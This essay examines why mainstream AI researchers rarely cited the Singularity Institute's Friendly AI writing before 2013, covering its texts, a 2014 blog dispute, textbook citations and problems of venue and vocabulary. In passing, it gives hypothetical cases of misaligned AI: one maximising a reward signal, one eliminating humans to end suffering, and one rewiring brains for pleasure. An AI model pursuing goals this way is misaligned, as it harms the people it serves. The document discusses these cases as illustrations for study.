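# Why mainstream AI researchers did not cite the Singularity Institute's research

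## The Singularity Institute and what it wrote, 2000 to 2012

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit that worked on how to make very advanced artificial intelligence safe. It kept that name from 2000 until January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In those years its people wrote a book-length design document, shorter essays, two chapters in an academic book, a long report on decision theory and many blog posts. Mainstream AI researchers, meaning those who publish in the established AI and machine-learning conferences and journals, seldom cited any of this work, and the reasons are disputed.

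Three terms recur in the Institute's writing. The oldest is *intelligence explosion*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to improve their own design. Each improved machine would then find further improvements, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), the Institute's short overview of its work, explains that the speed of this process depends on two opposing pressures: better AI speeds up AI research, but the easiest improvements run out first.

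The *Singularity* is a predicted break in history caused by machines more intelligent than people. People who use the term agree on little else. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized it in 1993, stressed that people cannot foresee a world containing minds greater than their own. The inventor Ray Kurzweil tied it to steady exponential growth in computing and other technologies. The Institute mostly meant Good's intelligence explosion, though readers could not tell this from its name.

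*Friendly AI* was the Institute's own phrase. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied it to AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and that benefit people without harming them. The 2010 overview defined it more tightly as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the system improves itself. The phrase did not imply a machine with human feelings of friendship. It also named the research on building such AI.

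### The people and the changes of course

According to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Institute on 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky was twenty and had already published several long plans for a superhuman AI online. In a much later strategy statement, MIRI wrote that the founders had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption once he looked into it, and MIRI dates its shift to safety to around 2003. The shift cannot have been that abrupt, because the Institute's declared purpose from the beginning was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and Yudkowsky published his first long treatment of Friendliness as a design problem in June 2001.

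Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Institute, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that until 2004 it was "just Eliezer Yudkowsky, doing early FAI [Friendly AI] research". The Institute began a side project in 2001 to build a programming language for AI, called Flare, and cancelled it in 2003. The organisation grew from 2004. Tyler Emerson became executive director that March, and the office moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area early in 2005. The following winter, the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000.

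Muehlhauser says that most of the institute's effort was going into outreach by 2006, and that this continued until early 2013. MIRI's strategy statement describes the same years more kindly, as a time of building communities and fields of inquiry around threats to human survival and around good reasoning in general, but under either description research took up the smaller share of the work.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own designs for a general AI, became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007, and the Institute supported the launch of his OpenCog software project a year later. Yudkowsky worked on the theory of goal-seeking AI between 2003 and 2009, part of the time with Marcello Herreshoff and, for one summer, also with Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay. The Institute took summer interns from 2008 and visiting fellows from 2009, when Michael Vassar became president.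 In March 2010 it held a decision-theory workshop whose participants continued their debate on a mailing list for years. Very little of this work was published. Muehlhauser believed that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress by 2012 than the public record showed, but outsiders could neither check this nor cite the unpublished work.

Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He had noticed a lot of inefficiency as an intern, and he set about making the Institute more professional. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had acquired the Institute's annual conference. The Institute changed its name on 30 January 2013.

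### The main texts

*Creating Friendly AI* runs to nearly 280 pages, including a 46-page glossary. Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that wants to be Friendly, because he did not expect anyone to be able to control a superhuman one. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed. He also wanted the AI to attend to what its programmers meant, so that it could correct their mistakes about what Friendliness requires. The document invites comment from "the academic and futurist communities". Its guide to relevant literature fits on two pages and includes sections for fiction and video.

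Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what such an AI should aim at. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred wants, which is the diamond, as distinct from the box he chose. Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV, extends this idea to everyone. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, and it acts where those wishes agree. It needs stronger agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If the wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

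Yudkowsky hedged the essay heavily. He expected it to be out of date within weeks, and according to a note in the text, it was out of date in two days. He also thought readers would enjoy arguing about CEV far too much, because which goals an AI should have is the easiest part of the subject to discuss. He thought the hard part was specifying any goal at all without disaster. For example, an AI whose goal is a "reward button" that people press when the AI pleases them might fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers standing for reward.

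The two book chapters are the Institute's most conventional publications of the decade. Oxford University Press published both in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), after Yudkowsky had posted drafts on the Institute's website. One draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), surveys psychological experiments for people who assess catastrophes. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure, although two events together can never be more likely than either one alone.

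The other chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", is about AI itself. Yudkowsky warned against imagining an AI as a kind of person, and he distinguished giving an AI the wrong goal from writing code that does not carry out the intended one. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, the chain dies out after an average of about 1,700 improvements (1/(1 − 0.9994)). At 1.0006, it can go on indefinitely. Such a small difference separates a modest gain from an explosion, so he thought slow progress in AI research offers little reassurance about how fast a finished AI would improve itself.

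Yudkowsky also complained in this chapter that Friendly AI was "absent from the conceptual landscape" of AI research. He wrote in 2007 that he had found only short non-technical papers with almost no references in common. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) had written more bluntly that there were no major works on the topic to cite. He granted exceptions in footnotes. The 2003 edition of the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had a section on the risks of AI, and a journal issue on machine ethics, the study of how machines could be made to act ethically, came out just after he finished the draft. The neglect may have been mutual, since Yudkowsky saw little in the academic literature that he could build on.

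The last of the main texts belongs to philosophy as much as to AI. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) starts from Newcomb's Problem, which philosophers have argued over since 1969. A being that has never predicted wrongly offers you two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and holds $1 million if the being predicted that you would take it alone, or nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theorists choose the act with the best physical effects. Since the boxes are already filled, they take both and leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theorists choose the act they would be happiest to learn they had done, so they take only the opaque box and leave with $1 million.

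The evidential rule gives bad advice in another case, in which a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects a little. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew die, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing is plainly sensible, but the evidential rule advises against it because chewing is evidence of having the gene. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should decide as though it were determining the output of its own computation, wherever that output makes a difference. The agent then takes one box, because the being's forecast depends on that computation, and chews the gum, because having the gene does not.

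The Institute also produced shorter introductions and, towards the end of the period, a few more technical papers by de Blanc and by Daniel Dewey, a research associate.

### Where readers could find it

The earliest channel was e-mail. SL4, a discussion list on superintelligent AI, existential risk and transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits), began in February 2000, a few months before the Institute did. In April 2001 the Institute also used a mailing list to announce an "open commentary" version of the Friendly AI text. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, went up on Kurzweil's website the following month.

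The economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there at length about reasoning and its failures. In February 2009 he set up *LessWrong*, a community blog on the same subjects, and that spring he finished the long series of essays known as the Sequences. Many of the Institute's visiting fellows had first come across the Institute through *LessWrong*. Research also appeared there. Yudkowsky had arrived at timeless decision theory around 2005 but wrote up little of it before 2009. He then posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* because a reader, Wei Dai, had asked why he had not explained the central idea earlier and saved people the guesswork. The post lists starting points for readers able to rebuild the theory themselves. The full report came out the next year.

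The Institute presented its work to the public mainly through the Singularity Summit, which began as a one-day event at Stanford University in May 2006 and ran seven times in all. The Summit consisted of talks by scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists, and was not the kind of conference where AI researchers publish their work.

The Institute published most of its longer work on its own website as technical reports, which are research papers that an organisation issues itself, without outside review. Such reports can change or lose their standing suddenly. When Yudkowsky circulated the drafts of his two chapters, he called the one on AI the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* point to it instead.

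### How credit works in academic AI

Academic researchers publish through peer review, in which outside specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In AI, unlike most sciences, the leading conferences matter at least as much as journals. They include AAAI, IJCAI, ICML and the one now called NeurIPS. An author submits a complete paper, several reviewers judge whether it is correct, new and interesting, and the organisers reject most submissions. Accepted papers appear in the published proceedings, where others in the field will look for them, and count towards jobs and grants.

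A citation is an entry in a paper's list of references. Authors cite a work to credit a result, borrow a definition, sketch the background or disagree. Citation counts therefore measure how much a work is noticed and used, but they are weak evidence of approval. An author may also read a work without citing it, which makes it hard to tell from citations whether an idea spread.

Researchers can cite technical reports and blog posts. The references in Yudkowsky's own AI chapter include a 1989 report from the Xerox PARC laboratory and a reply that one of his critics had posted on a university web page. But a researcher who cites an unreviewed text has to vouch for it personally, unless it comes from a laboratory well known enough for readers to trust. Researchers also find much of their reading through the reference lists of papers they already know, so a text that those papers don't cite tends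 to remain uncited.

Commentators have offered five main reasons for the Institute's small place in the academic literature. The first is that it published where academics did not look, in language unfamiliar to them. The second is that it wrote to reach recruits, donors and a wider public rather than academics. The third is stigma, since talk of the Singularity sounded like science fiction and a researcher who cited the Institute risked looking foolish. The fourth is that it offered too few formal results, meaning definitions, theorems, algorithms or precisely stated problems that someone else could check and build on. The fifth, which concerns the field more than the Institute, is that AI researchers of the time were working on systems nowhere near human ability and had no use yet for an answer to the Institute's question.

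## Who cited the work and who did not

In 2011, before he joined the Institute, Muehlhauser pointed out that it had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals, which he thought almost unheard of for a ten-year-old research institute. He had read most of the literature on machine ethics and believed that Yudkowsky had been ahead of it since about 2001, so he did not mean this as an attack. He suspected that the lack of such papers was one reason the field had not caught up.

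His statement covers only journals, so it leaves out the two chapters in the Oxford volume and a few conference papers. That same year, Yudkowsky (2011) argued in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that no simple design will make an AI Friendly, and that builders would do better to have the system learn human values in detail. Springer, an ordinary academic publisher, released the six-page paper in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. But the conference served a small community on the edge of AI research, and few people at AAAI or ICML would have looked there.

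Muehlhauser's remark concerned what the Institute published, and a separate argument, three years later, concerned who cited it.

### The dispute of October 2014

The argument took place on the blogging site Tumblr between su3su2u1, a pseudonymous critic with a doctorate in physics who worked in machine learning, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had once or twice done odd jobs for the organisation. Alexander gathered the exchange into *Tumblr on MIRI*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. The organisation had been called MIRI for nearly two years by then, but most of the record they argued about dated from its years as the Singularity Institute.

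The critic jibed that MIRI mainly produced fan fiction and blog posts, then noted that its website listed 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations for the organisation's whole existence. The critic wrote that most physics students publish as much on their own by the end of a doctorate, in about half the time. None of the papers had many citations, and the few they had came from what the critic called an echo chamber, in which MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, cited each other.

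If Muehlhauser's 2011 remark was right, nearly all six of these papers must date from the three years after it, unless some appeared in outlets he did not regard as established journals. The Institute would then have published even fewer papers before its renaming than the critic counted. But the critic applied the standards of physics, where a conference talk counts for little. In AI, a conference paper can be a researcher's main publication, so some of the 13 presentations deserved more credit than they got.

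Later in the Slate Star Codex post, the critic made two harsher comparisons: some individual physicists had published more peer-reviewed papers since 2005 than MIRI had posted on its own website, and the critic's most cited physics paper had more citations than all of MIRI's journal papers combined. Nobody could check the second claim, because the critic was writing under a pseudonym and could not name the paper. Even if it is true, the comparison is lopsided. Alexander's side pointed out that a student who writes about quarks joins a large community with decades of earlier work, whereas almost nobody was writing about the control of superhuman machines.

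Alexander partly conceded the echo chamber criticism. He found that a typical list of MIRI citations included a lot of Bostrom, but also repeatedly included the general AI theorist Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and Ben Goertzel. He wrote that a circle of four or five people is normal for a small specialty. His own research at the time concerned a psychiatric screening questionnaire studied by three or four teams, who mostly cite one another without anyone objecting.

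The analogy has two weaknesses. Goertzel had been the Institute's director of research, and by Alexander's own account Yampolskiy was on MIRI's list of research advisers, so the wider circle was less independent than the extra names make it seem. The critic also complained about who was missing from the circle. Researchers who study a questionnaire write for one another and for the occasional psychiatrist, but the Institute wanted people who build AI to change what they were doing, and hardly any of those people cited its work.

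Alexander also answered the critic by naming mainstream figures who had taken notice. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had cited Yudkowsky in the standard AI textbook, Russell's website linked to MIRI, and he was due to attend its next research workshop. Several people with doctorates in computer science had agreed to serve as advisers. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that working with someone, in the academic sense, means publishing with them, and that attending a workshop or lending one's name falls short of that. If Russell wanted to help, the critic thought, he would do best to publish a good technical result with Yudkowsky in a good journal.

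Alexander and his allies, one of them a MIRI employee, offered several explanations for the shortage of citations. They said that until recently the staff had mostly studied questions such as when advanced AI might arrive, which had no journal and which machine-learning researchers had no reason to cite work on. They added that MIRI had only just moved from outreach to mathematics and was short of people who could turn results into publishable papers. Some of Alexander's friends also argued that academics waste half their lives trying to get published, which MIRI had enough private money to avoid. The critic rejected the change of course as an excuse, having heard Institute speakers say well before 2013 that Friendly AI research was its main purpose and that it was uniquely able to do it.

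The exchange on Slate Star Codex ended with the critic's best argument. If outreach is meant to get AI researchers to work on the Institute's ideas, the critic argued, its success should be judged by what AI researchers cite, and praise from famous people is at best a means to that end. Alexander had taken the critic to mean that publications bring prestige and prestige brings attention. On the critic's view, a paper can be important without a huge number of citations, but not with only one or two, because importance consists in other people using the work.

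Counting citations works for research that builds openly on other research, but less well for influence that leaves no trace in a list of references. Alexander mentioned Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had received an Institute grant for his early work and later helped persuade Google to set up an AI ethics board. Alexander admitted, though, that he could not tell whether Legg and the others would have done the same if they had never heard of the Institute.

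Alexander eventually accepted the point that had started the dispute, that MIRI had done a poor job of getting results published and cited in journals. He disputed only whether that was a fair test of a small organisation in a new field. His concession is better evidence of MIRI's poor record than the critic's calculations, because he was one of MIRI's defenders.

### What Russell and Norvig cited

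*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the clearest case of mainstream AI researchers citing the Institute before 2013. The textbook was then in use at about 1,200 universities and was the 22nd most cited publication in computer science, according to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). The third edition (2010) has a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. Russell and Norvig give a paragraph or two each to lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, people losing their sense of being unique, harmful uses, and the loss of accountability. They then give three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race.

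Russell and Norvig ask whether AI is riskier than ordinary software and find three sources of danger. First, an AI may misjudge the state of the world. For example, a missile defence system could mistakenly detect an attack and launch a counterattack. Second, it may have the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering could conclude that it is best to have no humans, because people would suffer even in paradise. Third, an AI that learns may develop behaviour that nobody intended. They consider this last danger the most serious and the only one unique to AI. They quote Good on the intelligence explosion, mention Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and discuss Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics before turning to Yudkowsky.

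They cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. They credit him with the view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, but should expect their design to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns. They then put the problem in their own terms, as one of "mechanism design", which in economics means setting the rules of a game so that the players' own choices lead to a good result. They write of checks and balances on evolving AI systems. At least one of Yudkowsky's readers wondered whether they had misread him.

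Their next argument is close to the subject of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. They argue that giving an AI a fixed goal won't work because morals change. A super-powerful AI built in 1800 with the prevailing morals of the time would be fighting today to bring back slavery. But an AI free to revise its goals might reason that humans kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, that human brains are primitive compared with its own, and that it may therefore kill humans. They then discuss Steve Omohundro, who had suggested that even a chess program could endanger society and who was on MIRI's list of advisers by 2014.

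Russell and Norvig, two of the best-known mainstream AI researchers, did cite the Institute, and at more than passing length, in the textbook from which most students learned the subject. They described the Institute's chapter as part of surveying a debate for students, and did not use it to solve a research problem. They also chose a text published by a university press rather than one of the technical reports.

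Mainstream researchers also did not need the Institute to raise the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls that the first edition of his AI textbook, published in 1995, five years before the Institute was founded, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" It described good and bad possibilities without deciding between them. Russell, a leading mainstream researcher himself, adds that by 2010, when the third edition came out, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, but they were mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers.

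By 2013 Russell had decided that the issue belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important one facing humanity. That year he organised a panel on the effects of AI at IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences. Three of the four other panellists, Henry Kautz, Joanna Bryson and Sebastian Thrun, were established computer scientists. The fourth, Anders Sandberg, came from the Future of Humanity Institute.

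### Counts from two indexes

By January 2025, PhilArchive, an online archive and index of philosophy, listed 21 citations of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, or about one a year since Yudkowsky wrote it two decades earlier. Springer's website showed 21 citations of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* as of April 2024, by which time readers had opened the paper's page 3,065 times.

Both totals overstate how often the work was cited in the early period, because they include citations made after AI safety had grown into a field. The first four citations of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that PhilArchive displays all date from 2020 to 2022. They come from philosophers and ethicists, such as Iason Gabriel in *Minds and Machines* and Seth Baum in *AI & Society*. PhilArchive mostly indexes philosophy, so this does not show that AI researchers ignored the essay. But a total of only 21 citations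 over twenty years, from a sympathetic discipline, makes a large early readership among academics unlikely.

The academic papers that cited Yudkowsky before 2014 fit the same pattern, and none of those described here appeared at a major AI conference. The most prominent is David Chalmers's 2010 article on the Singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers is a leading philosopher of mind and did not belong to the Institute's circle. In 2012 *Minds and Machines* published one paper by Bostrom on the goals of advanced AI and another by Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on keeping an AI confined to answering questions. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published on safety engineering in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. Kaj Sotala, a Slate Star Codex reader who had once been paid by MIRI, also pointed to a law-journal article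 that cited MIRI's work in proposing to regulate AI.

The critic's charge of an echo chamber is partly right. Allies wrote a good share of the early citations, but the citations by Chalmers and in the law journal show that the Institute also had outside readers, though they came from disciplines other than AI.

The 2011 paper, in turn, cited little mainstream AI research. Of its nine references, two are to the established AI researchers Drew McDermott and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Others are to an e-mail on the SL4 list, a report on the Institute's own website and a web page of funny stories about bad programming.

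### What citation counts leave out

PhilArchive's entry for *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* shows why such counts need caution. Somebody added it in December 2020, sixteen years after the essay appeared, and gave the date as 2001. Indexes add journals and conference proceedings more or less automatically because publishers supply the details. A report on an organisation's website gets a record only if someone creates one, and citations of it can easily be missed when they give different titles or dates.

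Recent surveys of AI safety research have the same gap on a larger scale. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, in November 2023. They also followed the references of eleven influential papers, which added some work that was not peer reviewed. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidate papers. They acknowledge that this leaves out most preprints (papers posted online before review) and all discussion on forums such as *LessWrong*, where much of the argument about AI safety takes place.

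Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. Neither the title nor the abstract of Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper contains one. He wrote of Friendly AI and "a positive outcome", so a search like theirs could easily miss a published paper that is entirely about AI safety.

In their survey *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted publications up to 2019 and remarked that a considerable amount of interesting work on the subject appears only in preprints, blogs and blog comments. They wrote that this makes ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented, but they did not measure this.

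In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) study how the two fields relate by mapping who writes papers together. They avoid using citations, which they regard as a noisy sign of whether anyone has absorbed an idea. Their sample was 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, on either AI safety or AI ethics, meaning work on present harms such as biased systems. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

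This gives Alexander some support. If researchers who attend the same large conferences still co-author so heavily within their own camps, a group's insularity doesn't prove that its work is bad. But the comparison is limited, because people choose co-authors more narrowly than they choose works to cite, and both of these camps publish in mainstream venues. Roytburg and Miller also trace the origins of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom they call philosophers. This credit is generous by the standards of 2014, though it comes in a brief sketch of the field's history.

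Filling these gaps would do little to improve the Institute's early record. If the indexes included every forum post and technical report, they would show far more readers than 21 citations suggest, but most of those readers would be people who already followed the Institute. Indexes are most complete for the journals and conference proceedings where mainstream AI researchers publish.

### How far the premise holds

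Researchers writing for the main AI conferences and journals seldom cited the Institute's self-published work, especially its technical reports on Friendly AI. They also neglected its few conference papers, though to a lesser degree. Russell and Norvig did cite the 2008 chapter in their textbook, and philosophers and the Institute's allies cited it and other texts in philosophy journals. The neglect lasted from 2000 until at least 2013, and in October 2014 a hostile critic and a friendly blogger agreed that it had not ended. The evidence for it is low citation totals and testimony from people on both sides, not a year-by-year count, so it can't rule out occasional citations.

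## The explanation that the work was published in the wrong places and the wrong language

Muehlhauser's *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011) makes the fullest case for this explanation. In this *LessWrong* post, he complained that the Institute (SIAI) had no journal papers. He argued that academics had not caught up with the Institute because its work appeared in places they did not look and in language they did not use. He had never published in a philosophy journal himself, and said he was mostly passing on advice from people who had.

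### How the Institute could lose a willing reader

According to Muehlhauser, academics have far more to read than they have time for, so they need a quick way to discard most of it, and many discard whatever has not passed peer review. His example was Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a Dutch philosopher interested in the same questions as the Institute. Muehlhauser could not tell whether Lokhorst had read Yudkowsky. Lokhorst may never have heard of him, or may have been unwilling to risk his time on work that no journal had reviewed.

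Suppose a specialist opens *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* out of curiosity. She soon finds unfamiliar terms for things her field has already named. She works out that Yudkowsky is proposing an "idealized preference" theory, which is based on what people would want under better conditions. She knows of many published objections to such theories, and the essay mentions none of them. She decides the rest is unlikely to teach her anything and stops reading. Muehlhauser thought she would be making a mistake, but he sympathised, because anyone who filters that hard will miss a few good things.

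The essay ends with a long set of questions that Yudkowsky had received, several of them from named members of the Institute's online circle. One questioner worries that a majority's extrapolated wishes could override a minority's rights. Another asks whether an AI that models people in enough detail would be creating new people. The replies are candid and often interesting, but a philosopher would find no answer to the critics in her own field.

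The best evidence in the thread is Muehlhauser's own experience. He already accepted the argument for an intelligence explosion, and working on anything other than Friendly AI had come to seem rather pointless to him. Yet when he tried a few times to read *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, its terms confused him and he gave up before he fully understood it. He is only one reader, but he was unusually motivated and had a taste for philosophy. A busy professor would have had less reason to persist.

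Within weeks of this post, Muehlhauser wrote a short one arguing the other side, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). Commenters debated whether peer review makes sense as a filter. One argued that it helps readers outside an author's exact specialty, because they cannot easily tell whether the author is exaggerating, misdescribing rival positions or using earlier work selectively, and a referee can. A mathematician said that his colleagues are more likely to look at a preprint once a good journal has accepted it, though he called the effect weak.

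Another reader brought up Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, on a public preprint site. He never submitted it to a journal, but mathematicians read it anyway. Perelman already had a reputation, however, and an expert could check his proof line by line. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gave a stranger no comparable way to judge whether its author was worth hearing, so relying on a referee's opinion was more reasonable.

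Despite this filter, at least one trained philosopher found, read and credited an unreviewed technical report, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Another participant had just read a doctoral thesis on how to act when unsure what is right, from Rutgers University, which has one of the world's highest-ranked philosophy departments. The thesis's introduction named the report as one of three inspirations, along with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and discussed it at greater length than the other two.

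### One essay in two vocabularies

To show what he meant by the wrong language, Muehlhauser imagined that it was 2004 and that he and Yudkowsky were preparing *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for a journal. They would first have had to say what field the paper belonged to, which was not obvious because "machine ethics" had not yet prevailed over "artificial morality", "computational ethics" and Yudkowsky's own "Friendly AI". But only about two dozen works on the subject existed, so they could have read and cited them all and chosen the most useful of these terms.

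The next problem is the word "volition". Yudkowsky introduced it with an example in which Fred asks for box A although the diamond he wants is in box B. In philosophers' existing vocabulary, Fred desires the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and he is mistaken about the means. His "informed desire" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Muehlhauser saw no good reason to coin a new term, since there was already a large and precise literature on the idea to cite.

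Part of that literature concerns what Rosati (1995) named "Ideal Advisor" theories, which hold that a person's good is whatever a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to pursue. She traced the approach from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick through Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. These theories closely resemble Yudkowsky's proposal, although the philosophers wanted to explain what a person's good is, while Yudkowsky wanted instructions for a machine.

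A more serious difficulty was that Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" both for correcting people's beliefs and for predicting how their goals would change, which philosophers distinguish. Telling Fred where the diamond is corrects his belief without changing his goal. But *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also covers what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", and growing up can change their goals. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it leaves the killing out of his volition, even though Fred really wants it.

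Muehlhauser considered it a mistake to use one word for both correcting a belief and changing a goal, because much that is true of correcting a belief is false of changing a goal. Fred can check a corrected belief by opening the box. He has no such check for a changed goal, and the result may depend on which influences the AI imagines him growing up with. Yudkowsky had considered the difference. He measured an extrapolation by its "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. The diamond case is a short distance and the Steve case a medium one. He suggested that both would look short if people could routinely edit their own minds. His position is defensible, but a journal would have expected him to state the usual distinction and then argue against it.

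Muehlhauser also objected to smaller coinages. Yudkowsky used "spread" for what a philosopher would call uncertainty about what a person will want, for instance when there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. He used "muddle" for what is ordinarily called inconsistency or incoherence, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't. Yudkowsky described these measures as makeshift and expected to replace them, so he may have seen no point in matching them to anyone else's. The essay also has no list of references, so a reader who recognised the ideas behind the new words had no sign that Yudkowsky did too.

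To adapt the passage about the boxes for a journal, Yudkowsky might write that Fred desires the diamond as an end, that he desires box A as a means because of a false belief, and that his informed desire is therefore for box B. Yudkowsky would then cite Brandt and Railton for the notion of informed desire and explain what an AI adds to the familiar problem. This version would keep most of his meaning, and a philosopher would recognize the debate by the second sentence.

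The following year, Muehlhauser carried out part of this exercise with Helm in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), a chapter for an academic volume from Springer. They approached Yudkowsky's proposal through existing philosophy, starting with desires about desires, such as those of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. They then asked what people would value once they had adjusted their particular preferences and general principles to fit each other, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They named the family of "ideal preference" or "full information" theories, gave seven references, and only then presented *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a member of that family, quoting Yudkowsky's description of it.

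The chapter cites well over a hundred works, and its standard vocabulary made it easier to criticize. Muehlhauser and Helm asked how far different people's values would converge, and referred readers to philosophers who had examined the question. They singled out the clause about growing up together as especially vulnerable. A specialist could have cited the chapter to support or dispute one of these points without first explaining what "muddle" meant.

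### Arguments spread over dozens of posts

Much of the Institute's reasoning was spread across multiple documents. Muehlhauser gave the example of a question that newcomers kept asking: why not just program the AI to make people as happy as possible? To follow the Institute's answer, a reader had to work through dozens of blog posts and articles. Each relied on terms and conclusions from earlier ones, so a reader who started in the middle could not judge it alone.

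Muehlhauser and Helm later dealt with the happiness question in about a page. They cited neuroscientists who think pleasure is a kind of gloss that certain brain regions add to sensations. A very powerful machine told to maximise human pleasure could therefore rewire people's brains to apply the gloss to something easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground. Readers can follow this without preparation, and they can look up the neuroscience if they doubt it.

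The Institute's writing was so scattered that even Ben Goertzel, its former director of research, could not find a clear argument for one of its main claims. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he discussed the claim that an advanced AI without provably Friendly foundations would probably be disastrous. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics, but he wrote that he had not found a clear logical argument for the claim anywhere, and that anyone who wanted one basically had to construct it. He constructed one and was not convinced by it. A clearer original might not have changed his mind, but he could then have disputed the Institute's argument instead of his own reconstruction.

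The problem is worse for an academic author, who needs a text that states a claim together with its reasons in order to credit or attack it. If the reasons are spread across thirty posts and the replies beneath them, the author must either summarise the whole argument and risk getting it wrong, or leave it out.

### Objections

A commenter on Muehlhauser's first post doubted that journals and vocabulary were the real obstacle. *Time* magazine and other outlets had reported that the Institute wanted to build Friendly AI. The commenter argued that a specialist in machine ethics who read such a story would want to know what the phrase meant and would not be put off by an odd website. Muehlhauser replied that a busy reader would start the essay and give up.

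His answer is good but limited. A specialist can learn from press coverage that the Institute exists, but the coverage doesn't make *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* easier to read. Still, the objection shows that the choice of venue explains less than it first seems to. Some specialists must have known where to look, and one patient reader among them could have restated the ideas for the rest. The language must therefore explain more of the lack of citations, unless something else about the Institute kept curious specialists away.

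The *LessWrong* reader Wei Dai searched for the philosophical terms that Muehlhauser had supplied and found that some of his own doubts about *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* matched standard objections to idealized preference theories. In one respect this supports Muehlhauser, because Dai had been working out for himself criticisms that philosophers had already published, and he found them quickly once he knew what to search for. The private vocabulary had cut off the Institute's followers from academic work, as well as academics from the Institute's work.

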